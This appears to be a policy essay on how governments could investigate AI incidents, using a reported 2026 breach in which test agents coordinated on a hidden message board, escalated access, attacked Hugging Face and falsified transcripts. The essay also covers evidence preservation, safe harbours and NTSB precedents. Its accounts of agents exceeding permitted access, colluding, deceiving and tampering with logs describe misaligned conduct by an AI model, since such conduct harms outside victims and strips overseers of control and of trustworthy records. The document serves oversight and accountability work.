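METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts. Even a full investigation may not find a definite cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as being at an early stage, and warns that collecting information about incidents does not alone reduce risk.

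Investigators can look for patterns by comparing incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of those involved both overreach and some deception. These cases suggest a pattern, but investigators could not explain it without evidence that only the developers have.

### Safeguards, managers and the fix

Investigators need alerts and test results to learn what a safeguard did, because documentation describes what it should do. They also need to know whether it was on. In the July tests, OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block hacking, so it could measure hacking skill. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the question was outside their remit. Investigators need to ask different questions about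 a filter that someone turned off than about one that failed, starting with who approved the decision and what they put in its place.

Answering those questions requires evidence about what managers knew and did. A monitoring log may show that an alert went off and when, an internal message may show who read it, and an interview may reveal why that person did nothing. Investigators need all three because the monitoring log looks the same whether a manager never received a warning or ignored it. The messages of the OpenAI team that saw agents communicating in May would show whether its members thought this was trivial or tried to raise it and gave up.

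Investigators also need to know when the company detected the incident and when it told the authorities. They would examine Anthropic's monitoring to explain why it took so long to detect the false police tip, and read emails between its engineers, managers and lawyers to explain why the police heard about it only in early October. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first, according to Fischer and Presta.

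Developers have an interest in declaring a problem fixed, so someone else should test the repair. For example, on 26 June agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to a shared internal system, where they were also leaving one another messages. OpenAI worked on the flaw that had given them this access, replaced the system with a fresh copy on 6 July and allowed experiments to restart the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents were leaving messages on the new copy.

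The repair may well have closed the flaw it targeted, but it did not stop agents from looking for ways to communicate or remove their ability to leave messages without administrator access. An investigator who asked only whether OpenAI had dealt with the flaw would have received a reassuring but incomplete answer.

### The evidence in the July 2026 case

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of these frameworks because the outside investigators carefully described what information they lacked. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

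OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can't show how many agents knew about the attack and stayed out of it. For the final visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators found that more than 90 percent of 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. That figure would mean little if they had looked only at agents whose transcripts showed signs of intrusion.

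They also tested how complete the evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing small parts, so the investigators had a record of only a little over 90 percent of that activity. Any investigator with two separate records of the same events can do a similar check, which is much better than relying on a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

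About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal prototype, which the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct tests of why the agents behaved as they did, so the investigators had to rely mainly on what the agents had written at the time.

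Training was also out of scope. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they accepted instructions from strangers on a message board. Investigators with access to the training environments could have examined whether it did, and their findings would matter to any developer that trains agents to work in teams.

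The attack slowed down around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. The investigators thought that something outside the agents had probably ended their runs, but they didn't know what. It may have been an automatic process, a technical failure, or an employee who had noticed something more than a week before OpenAI says it connected its agents with the attack. Nothing in the report suggests that an employee stopped them, but an official investigator would need to rule it out, and the records of OpenAI's computing systems could probably settle the question quickly.

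#### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents searched the evidence, picked out passages for people to examine and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

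They were not very reliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis did not clearly describe this as deceptive.

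GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule this out and doubted they would have noticed. They still thought AI help was worthwhile because they could not have done the work without it in the time they had.

A public investigator would have the same problem and could reduce it by using models from several developers, comparing their answers and having people read a random sample in full. This would cost money, and an agency that relied on free credits from the company under investigation would depend on that company for both its evidence and its pace of work. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the third, and it had to lift restrictions on hacking-related material before its own model could do the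 job.

### Preserving records and trusting them

OpenAI's repair on 6 July erased the messages that agents had left on the earlier system. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, but they could not check this. The engineers were presumably trying to secure the system quickly and did not know that its contents would matter. A rule requiring developers to copy a system before they repair it would have saved the evidence and delayed the repair by perhaps a few hours.

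The surviving records were not entirely trustworthy. The agents had falsified passages in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They found no sign of subtler changes but could not rule them out, because a successful forgery would be harder to spot.

There were similar doubts about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the system, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought significant changes were unlikely, because they had seen agents try to alter messages and fail, and because the agents had little reason to do it. However, the investigators had no transcripts from those last days.

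An AI agent may be able to alter the records of its own actions, so investigators should assume that any record the agent could access could be false. Developers can reduce this risk by sending logs immediately to a separate system where agents can't change or delete them. They can also record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that will no longer match the file if anyone alters it. A fingerprint doesn't show that the original record was accurate, so investigators would still want network logs or a victim's records for comparison.

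The exact time of each action would also help investigators. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the real times. If a developer recorded the time of every action, investigators would not need to make these estimates and could match its records with a victim's much more easily.

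The obligation to preserve evidence has to start early. By the time OpenAI knew on 20 July that its agents were responsible, the repair two weeks earlier had already erased the first messages. A better trigger would be any alert that an agent has gained access it should not have. Most such alerts would lead to nothing, and the developer could delete the preserved copies of the evidence after a fixed period.

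### Trade secrets, personal data and security

Developers have real reasons to limit what investigators see, although the same reasons can also hide embarrassing facts.

Trade secrets are the hardest problem because the evidence that best explains an incident is often commercially valuable. OpenAI removed figures about the scale of the tests from the outside investigators' report, along with some context about how it had trained and used the internal prototype. A competitor might learn something from these details, but another developer's safety team might need them to judge whether its own models could do the same thing.

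Investigators can often examine confidential material without removing it from the developer's control. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers let investigators use models on site or through a specially built connection, with technical support. They point to tests of OpenAI's o1 model that British and American government institutes carried out with the company before the model's release. Those tests took place by agreement and before anything had gone wrong. Investigators working on site also need permission to take away their notes and a private workspace, because a developer that owns the computers may be able to see what they search for.

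Deciding what to publish is separate from deciding what investigators can see. In the July case, OpenAI decided what to redact. A fairer procedure would let the company mark what it considers secret and argue for its removal. The investigator, or a judge in a dispute, would then decide and could reject the company's claims. The NTSB already handles trade secrets roughly this way.

Personal data matters most when an incident involves the public. A transcript from a companion chatbot could contain a teenager's most private thoughts. Ezell and colleagues suggest including only redacted or non-sensitive logs in an incident report and keeping the complete version for investigators who need it, with anonymous identifiers in place of names. Internal tests usually involve fewer real people, but an agent that breaks into another company may copy its customers' data into the transcript. It is better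 to store that transcript securely and let very few people open it than to delete it, because deletion would also destroy the evidence of what the agent took.

Some evidence is dangerous in itself. Transcripts of a successful attack can contain stolen passwords and working methods for breaking into systems, and anyone who stole a frontier model could run it without its developer's safeguards. Investigators should therefore avoid unnecessary copies and assign the most sensitive work to staff who have passed government security checks. The model can stay on the developer's premises. These risks do not justify withholding the evidence from investigators altogether, since the developer's own employees already handle it.

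### What a request can obtain

A body that can only make requests could meet several of these needs by collecting victims' records, reading published documentation, interviewing people who volunteer, and asking a developer to demonstrate its repair. It could also publish standards before an incident happens. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has issued an incident response framework based on the premise that incidents are inevitable. The framework adds observability (whether people can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it) as criteria for judging AI systems. A developer that followed the framework would have better records when officials asked for them.

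A cooperative developer might provide nearly everything else, and OpenAI did hand over its transcripts. But a body that relies on cooperation can't count on getting internal messages, evidence of managers' decisions or access to training data, which a company has the most reason to withhold. The body also can't make a company preserve records, and it may never learn that a sample it received was selective.

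Ordinary compulsory powers may not be enough. A subpoena can produce documents and testimony, but it is less clear whether it could force a developer to restore an encrypted model and let investigators run hundreds of tests on it. A law for AI incidents should grant that power explicitly, just as the NTSB has authority to decide how to test physical evidence. Retraining a model for an investigation would need separate rules about who pays.

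#### The voluntary practices of October 2026

Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) the week after Anthropic disclosed its false visa applications. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for developers, including one on collecting, retaining and analysing evidence and another on notifying the government. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to reconstruct what agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write a report after each incident.

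The definitions are broader than those in state laws. A "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. This includes incidents during development that affect nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

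The agencies do not count an agent's actions as a control incident if an adversary directed them, for example through hidden instructions in a web page. Someone therefore has to find out why the agent acted before deciding whether the event was a control incident, so companies should preserve evidence after any serious breach of limits and classify the event later.

The agencies advise developers to use single-use infrastructure where possible, so that agents can't coordinate through shared systems. This might have prevented the message board in July. But a developer that discards a computing environment after each run also discards any logs inside it, unless it has already copied them elsewhere.

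Because the practices are voluntary, a government that can only request information could already publish a similar document. The practices help honest developers know what evidence to keep, but they don't give officials a way to obtain it after an incident.

#### GovAI's recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends turning much of this into law. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and specifying what data developers must preserve. The brief notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation.

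Another recommendation is more reliable attribution, meaning the ability to tell whose agent did something. If Hugging Face's staff had been able to identify the agents in July, they could have called OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI could have secured its records while the agents were still running. One method is to attach an identifier to each agent's internet traffic, but an agent that has escaped its limits might not carry one. Developers would also need to keep records of their agents' outgoing connections so they could check them quickly when a victim called.

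The duty to preserve data is probably the most useful item on the list for a government with investigative powers only. It costs much less than an investigation, it applies before anyone knows about an incident, and it makes every later request or subpoena more likely to succeed. But it needs an obstruction penalty for companies that ignore it.

#### A federal investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create an investigative body modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the July breach and OpenAI's conduct. The proposed body could compel documents and testimony, hire people able to examine the systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR.

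*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, had already proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. The 2026 breaches make the proposal easier to judge, because outsiders can now see what an investigation that relied on consent left out.

An investigator with compulsory powers could have asked about safeguards and managers' decisions without OpenAI's agreement, and could have demanded records of what stopped so many agents on 12 July. Those powers would not have recovered the messages that OpenAI erased, and technical staff would still have needed time and computing power to understand the rest. The proposal is therefore much stronger when combined with GovAI's preservation duty.

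Arnold and Llerena also try to protect developers. Investigations would open only after clear triggers and cover only the incident. A statute could protect confidential information, and one agency could take priority so that companies did not have to answer to several at once. These limits are reasonable and might make companies less likely to fight subpoenas.

The requirement to stay within the incident could exclude relevant evidence if the law defined an incident by its dates. For example, an investigator confined to the days of the July attack would have missed the earlier message boards that could best explain it. Congress could instead let investigators follow any evidence reasonably connected to the cause, including earlier training and similar near misses at the same company.

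## What becomes of the findings

An investigator who can't give orders depends on others to make changes. The company or agency that receives a recommendation may accept it, or publicity may make refusing too embarrassing or expensive. A regulator, court or legislature may also take up the findings and use powers that the investigator lacks. The prospect of such action can make witnesses less willing to talk to the investigator.

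### Advice that somebody has to answer

American law requires the transport secretary to answer the NTSB's recommendations, though no one is obliged to follow them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135*, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse. The secretary must also give a timetable for any promised action and reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes the recommendations and replies in a free online database. Each year the secretary must tell Congress which recommendations about airlines the department has refused or not yet finished carrying out.

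In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 internal procedures for replying to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its agencies must now answer urgent recommendations within 30 days and meet the NTSB at least quarterly. They must also tell the department's leaders about any recommendation that has reached an impasse over cost or practical difficulty, so an official can't set it aside without the leaders' knowledge.

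Airlines and manufacturers have no such duty under this section. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, a page of tips for recipients, lists "Please respond" as its first tip. For AI the usual recipient would be a developer, so a government that copied the American rule would need to extend it to companies. The burden would be small, because a developer could still reject a recommendation if it explained why in public. But a written refusal might later help a claimant show that the company knew about a danger, so lawyers would probably draft the replies, and some would be vague.

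#### How much advice people take

NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* reports that the agency closed 113 recommendations in 2025 with an "acceptable" result and 12 with an "unacceptable" one, which is an acceptance rate of 90 percent. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page gives lower totals for the same year, 67 and 9, but a similar rate of 88 percent. Official rates from 1988 to 2008 were a little above 80 percent.

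These figures depend on how the board classifies closures. NTSB's *status definitions*, an archived list, defines a closure as acceptable if the recipient has completed the recommended action or an alternative that meets the same objective. A closure is unacceptable if the recipient disagrees and the board concludes that more correspondence would be pointless, or if the recipient takes too long. If a recipient persuades the board that the recommendation was mistaken, the board closes it as "reconsidered", which is neither a success nor a failure.

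The acceptance rate also leaves out every recommendation still open, including those that recipients have so far refused. At the end of 2025 the transport agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 of these.

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable (2025) | Closed, unacceptable (2025) | Still open, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
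| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other transport department offices | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The highway agency has a perfect record among the recommendations closed in 2025, but also the longest list of unsatisfactory open ones. The 90 percent figure alone therefore doesn't prove that advice works, since the open cases in the right-hand column matter too. Adding the two together to calculate a failure rate would also be misleading, because the open cases have built up over many years and the closures come from one.

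*Up in the Air*, an analysis by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues of aviation recommendations since 2000, counts 1,396 that the NTSB had sent to the FAA. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of these as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash. Fifteen of those still open were more than ten years old.

Cost is a common reason for refusal. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that his agency had to show that the benefits of a new rule justified its costs, whereas the NTSB could recommend whatever it liked. The NTSB's archived definitions confirm that it does not do formal cost-benefit studies. Some of its advice is therefore probably not worth following, which is a decent argument for leaving the decision to someone else. For example, an AI investigator might recommend that developers keep every transcript for ten years without having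 to work out what the storage would cost or what a thief could do with the transcripts.

### The Washington midair collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The case is a good test of how much advice can achieve, because the NTSB had recommended a remedy long before the crash.

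The remedy concerns a system called ADS-B. Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the aircraft around them, but the FAA doesn't require it. In a simulation for the investigation, an ADS-B In system warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds.

The NTSB had been asking for ADS-B In since February 2008. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes the FAA's response when the board tried again in 2021, after two sightseeing planes had collided in Alaska. The FAA first agreed that such systems improve safety but preferred voluntary adoption. When the NTSB objected, the FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that it would "not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements at this time". It repeated that position in 2024. The law on replies worked as intended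 in that anyone could read the refusal, but there was still no rule when the later collision happened.

The board did get quick results on a narrower point. In March 2025, less than two months after the crash, it issued urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The crash was still fresh in people's minds, and the remedy didn't require new equipment in thousands of aircraft.

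In January 2026 the board adopted its final report, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Its statement of probable cause included the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations, such as those on ADS-B In.

#### The dispute over the ALERT Act

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but Congress can require them. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and leaders of two House committees then proposed a broader bill, the ALERT Act. In a letter released on 26 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) told the House leaders that it couldn't support the ALERT Act as written, because the bill would carry out only a few of the board's recommendations and would not require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. The board also published a comparison of the bill with its recommendations and gave the committees technical help.

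Less than a month later, the committees produced a revised text. The NTSB said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would address the board's recommendations once agencies had completed the required actions. The House passed the bill in April.

This was a considerable success for a body that can't give orders. Because the board's recommendations were specific, it could show legislators exactly where their bill fell short. Legislators could much more easily have claimed to have followed a recommendation to "improve collision avoidance". An AI investigator should likewise write "copy the logs to a machine the agents can't reach" rather than "strengthen monitoring".

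The FAA's replies appeared on 18 May, the last day of the 90-day period. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven of nearly three dozen recommendations and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027. The agency promised to begin writing a rule on ADS-B In but noted that Congress might dictate the timing. In many other replies, it promised only to review or evaluate the matter. The Army agreed, at least in intent, with all but one of the eight recommendations addressed to it.

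By 27 July the two chambers had still not agreed on a final bill. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps behind the crash. That seems a little harsh, since the FAA had by then stopped relying on pilots to keep helicopters and planes apart by sight in most controlled airspace. But most of the 50 recommendations were still open.

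On 7 December 2026, committee leaders announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act. It would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*) and stop military aircraft from switching off their broadcasts on routine and training flights (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). The agreement was not yet law, but the leaders expected to put it into a large year-end package, and *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a vote was likely that week.

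If Congress passes the bill, the requirement will take effect about 23 years after the NTSB first recommended it. Even to get this far, it took a collision that was the deadliest American air crash since 2001, and repeated lobbying at the Capitol by relatives of the dead. An AI incident that hurts nobody will leave no bereaved relatives to lobby, so a good recommendation after a near miss could easily go unanswered until something worse happens.

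### When a company rejects the findings

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who could compel evidence but not order changes, has had less success with companies.

In April 2019 the federal commissioner and his counterpart in British Columbia reported that Facebook had broken privacy law by letting an outside app collect data about its users and their friends. Some of the data had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook disputed the findings and rejected the recommendations. The commissioner went to the Federal Court in 2020 and lost in 2023, partly because the judge found too little evidence. The judge noted that the commissioner had not used the power to compel it. An appeal court reversed the decision in September 2024.

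As the judge's complaint suggests, an investigator who relies on cooperation may get informal answers that explain what happened but don't persuade a court. If a recommendation is backed only by the threat of a lawsuit, the investigator has to collect evidence as though the lawsuit were certain, and the company will treat the investigator as an opponent from the start.

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs copied from the internet. In February 2021 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly reported that this was unlawful. Clearview rejected the findings, arguing in part that Canadian law did not apply to it. The federal commissioner had no power to issue orders against Clearview, but the three provincial authorities did, and in December 2021 they ordered it to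 stop collecting such images in their provinces and delete those it had.

The Clearview case comes close to a controlled comparison, because all four authorities had the same evidence about the company. The power to give orders let the provinces take another step within a year, but Clearview challenged the orders, and British Columbia's Supreme Court didn't uphold that province's order until December 2024. A foreign company willing to litigate can resist an order for years, much as it can ignore advice.

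Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, and in January 2026 widened an inquiry into X to cover Grok's sexualised images. Whatever the findings, the federal privacy act as it stood in early 2025 gave the commissioner no power to order either company to change its practices. A government bill, C-27, would have added that power, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

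### What publicity can do

Publicity works when a reader of the findings can help or hurt the company. Customers can leave, investors can sell and legislators can write a law. Microsoft, for example, needed to keep a government customer satisfied when the Cyber Safety Review Board published its criticism. Clearview sold mainly to police forces and had already left the Canadian market, so a critical report from Canada did it little harm.

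Frontier developers are probably somewhere in between. They want business customers and investors to trust them, but a customer who relies on a developer's best model may not want to switch because of something that happened in a test. Publicity also fades, and a company can outlast it by promising to do better. GovAI's brief recommends a remedy that would suit a body with investigative powers only. Developers would have to write plans to fix the failures that investigators find, and somebody would check later that they had made the changes. A developer would then have to answer questions about the same failures again a year later.

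### Official action over the July 2026 breach

The Hugging Face breach has attracted far more attention from bodies that can punish or legislate than from bodies that can only investigate. In August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic with a total of 51 signatures, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley asked the company to provide, by 1 October, internal communications, technical information and the reasons for executives' decisions. He accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its own report and complained that the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had "limited visibility" into what led to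 the attack and what followed it. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a coalition of state attorneys general was also making inquiries by early November, as were the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida individually. On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

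| Who | What they have done | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | Sent letters to both companies | Publicity, legislation |
| Senate subcommittee | Opened an investigation and requested internal documents | Hearings, legislation |
| FTC | Demanded documents and testimony | A settlement or order |
| California | Served an investigative subpoena, then sued | A court judgment |
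| Alabama, Montana and Florida | Opened their own inquiries | Action under state law |
| European Commission | Reportedly planned formal investigations | Fines under the AI Act |

Senator Hawley's letter shows how findings from a voluntary investigation can contribute to an official one. The outside investigators had disclosed what they couldn't see, and Hawley used those limits as a reason to ask for more. That is good for the public, but a developer's lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to invite investigators who publish their terms.

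Congress has also begun to legislate without waiting for any of these inquiries. In early September two House members, one from each party, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for organisations that deploy AI agents. Such standards may be useful, but OpenAI was testing the agents in July and had not deployed them to do anybody's work. A bill drafted after an official investigation might have addressed what went wrong more directly. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, urges the government to examine systemic failures with regulation in mind.

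### How a lawsuit can silence a witness

Suppose the United States had an accident board for AI, and its investigators wanted to interview the engineer who recommended restarting OpenAI's tests on 7 July. She would be the best witness to what she had been told about the earlier break-in, whether anyone disagreed, and whether she felt pressed for time.

California is suing her employer. If she tells the board that she had doubts but went ahead, the state would want to know. The state's lawyers could ask the board for its notes, or question her themselves and compare the two accounts. Small differences are normal when people remember a hectic week, but they could make her look dishonest. If she thinks she might face criminal charges, she can refuse to answer questions that would incriminate her, even under a board subpoena.

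Her own lawyer would probably tell her to say as little as possible. The company's lawyers would want to attend, and to control any internal review so they could claim it was confidential legal advice. The board could still get logs and emails, but it would lose the explanation of why a sensible person made a bad decision, which is what other developers most need.

The engineer may also fear for her job. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Other employees will have noticed the firings, whatever the company's reasons were.

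A witness who expects a lawsuit next year has the same reasons to be careful as one already facing a lawsuit, so finishing interviews before lawyers get involved helps but does not solve the problem.

### Whether to separate learning from punishment

Supporters of separation can point to the engineer. They can also argue that a lawsuit narrows the inquiry. California has to prove that OpenAI broke the law, and OpenAI has to defend itself, so neither side has much reason to explore a contributing cause that doesn't help its case. If the scoring system gave agents an incentive to cheat, and every developer's scoring system did the same, an accident board would make that a central finding, but the litigants might never mention it. A settlement could then keep what they had learned confidential.

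The strongest reply comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who warn that an inquiry centred on the model can help the company defend itself. They describe the breach as the end of a 64-day series of ordinary management failures, running from 26 May, when a team first saw an agent using a message board, to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the model still running. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its own models were responsible, then took three days to shut down the research models and two more to stop training and inference (running the models).

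An investigator who starts with the model will ask why the agents scanned the network, while one who starts with management will ask who decided on 27 June that the test could continue. A jury that has read 90 pages about surprising agent behaviour may decide that nobody could have foreseen it. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the term "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional safeguard failures for which companies can be held accountable.

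Critics are right that a no-blame investigation can overlook an organization's failures, but it doesn't have to. In the Washington case, the NTSB included a federal agency's failures in its statement of probable cause. A statute that required AI investigators to examine management's decisions would answer much of the critics' objection and still let investigators study the model.

Keeping the investigation separate from legal proceedings has other drawbacks that a broader remit would not remove. Victims may have to pay for a second investigation to prove what a public body already knows. Prosecutors may miss a serious offence. A promise of confidentiality can also look like a favour to a rich company.

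Lawsuits can help a safety investigator because an American company that expects litigation generally has to preserve relevant evidence and may face court penalties if it doesn't. Without a preservation duty written for AI, California's suit may be one of the better protections for OpenAI's remaining records.

### Safe harbours for developers who report

GovAI proposes a compromise in which governments would pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.

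*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), went further. It suggested shielding developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers could pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The deposit would suit a government with investigative powers only, because developers would already have handed over the money and agreed to the terms, so the investigator would not need the power to fine them. Its weakness is that a developer with something to hide can decline to join.

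The July incidents show how hard it would be to write the terms. OpenAI admitted responsibility about a day after it found out, but one of its teams had seen the unauthorised messages in May. If the clock starts when any employee notices something odd, almost no company will qualify. If it starts when the chief executive hears, managers will have a reason not to tell the chief executive. A workable rule might start the clock when an employee responsible for safety or security knew, or plainly should have known, that an agent had broken its limits.

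Candour is just as hard to define. Anthropic's account in July was prompt but wrong in several ways, and the company corrected it in September. A safe harbour that required a complete report at once would penalise developers for reporting this way. It would be better to accept an early, partial report, require the developer to update it, and protect any corrections the developer volunteers.

A pilot of the safe harbour makes sense because nobody has tried one with AI, but it may not produce much evidence. There are only a few frontier developers, and serious incidents are fairly rare, so a rise from two reports to five could easily be due to chance. A larger obstacle is that more than one authority can act on the same incident. If the FTC had offered OpenAI a safe harbour in July, California could still have sued.

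### Designs in between

Legislators can choose full protection, partial protection or none. Suppose an engineer tells an investigator that she saw an alert on Friday and let the test continue because her manager wanted results by Monday. The manager had also told her this in an email. The table shows how three possible rules would apply to her account and the email.

| Rule | What a victim suing the company can use | What a prosecutor can use | Main weakness |
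|---|---|---|---|
| Protect statements but not underlying records | The email | The email | Managers may stop putting things in writing |
| Bar use in damages suits but not in criminal cases | The email, if the company has to produce it | Her account and the email | Does little for a witness who fears prosecution |
| Protect everything given to the investigator, but withdraw protection for concealment | The company's own copy of the email, plus the protected evidence if there was concealment | The same | Somebody has to decide what counts as concealment |

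The best approach is to keep witness statements confidential but not existing records. A witness may agree to talk only if her statement will be protected, whereas an email from before the investigation was written without any such promise. Leaving records unprotected also prevents a company from hiding embarrassing documents by giving them to the investigator.

One difficulty is that her account could tell a prosecutor exactly which email to look for, so the law would have to keep the account confidential as well as inadmissible, or forbid other agencies from using it as a lead. The law would also have to classify material that falls between a statement and a record. An AI agent's transcript, including its written reasoning, should count as a record, because an agent does not need legal protection to keep producing it. A company's internal analysis after the incident is harder to classify.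 If it counts as a record, lawyers will make sure it contains as little as possible, so there is a case for protecting the opinions in it but not the facts.

Barring use of the findings in damages suits but not in criminal cases would be easier to defend politically, because politicians don't want to be seen protecting criminals. It would help a company that fears thousands of claims. It may do almost nothing for the engineer, who is unlikely to be worth suing and cares much more about prosecution and her job. When a state sues a company to enforce state law, as California has done, the suit may be neither a private claim for damages nor a criminal prosecution. A statute would have to say whether the findings could be used in such a suit, and developers would probably lobby hard over the answer.

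Withdrawing protection from companies that conceal information gives them a reason to disclose everything, and it answers the complaint that a safe harbour rewards the dishonest. But if witnesses can lose their protection by forgetting something, they will again say as little as possible. The law should therefore require proof that a witness knowingly hid or falsified something important, and a court rather than the investigator should decide whether she did.

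It should also withdraw protection only from whoever concealed information. Many Cruise employees knew that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian. If investigators had later interviewed them under a promise of protection, and the company's omission had cancelled that promise for everyone, the honest employees would have lost their protection because of their managers' decision. Employees at other companies would have concluded that they could not rely on such promises.
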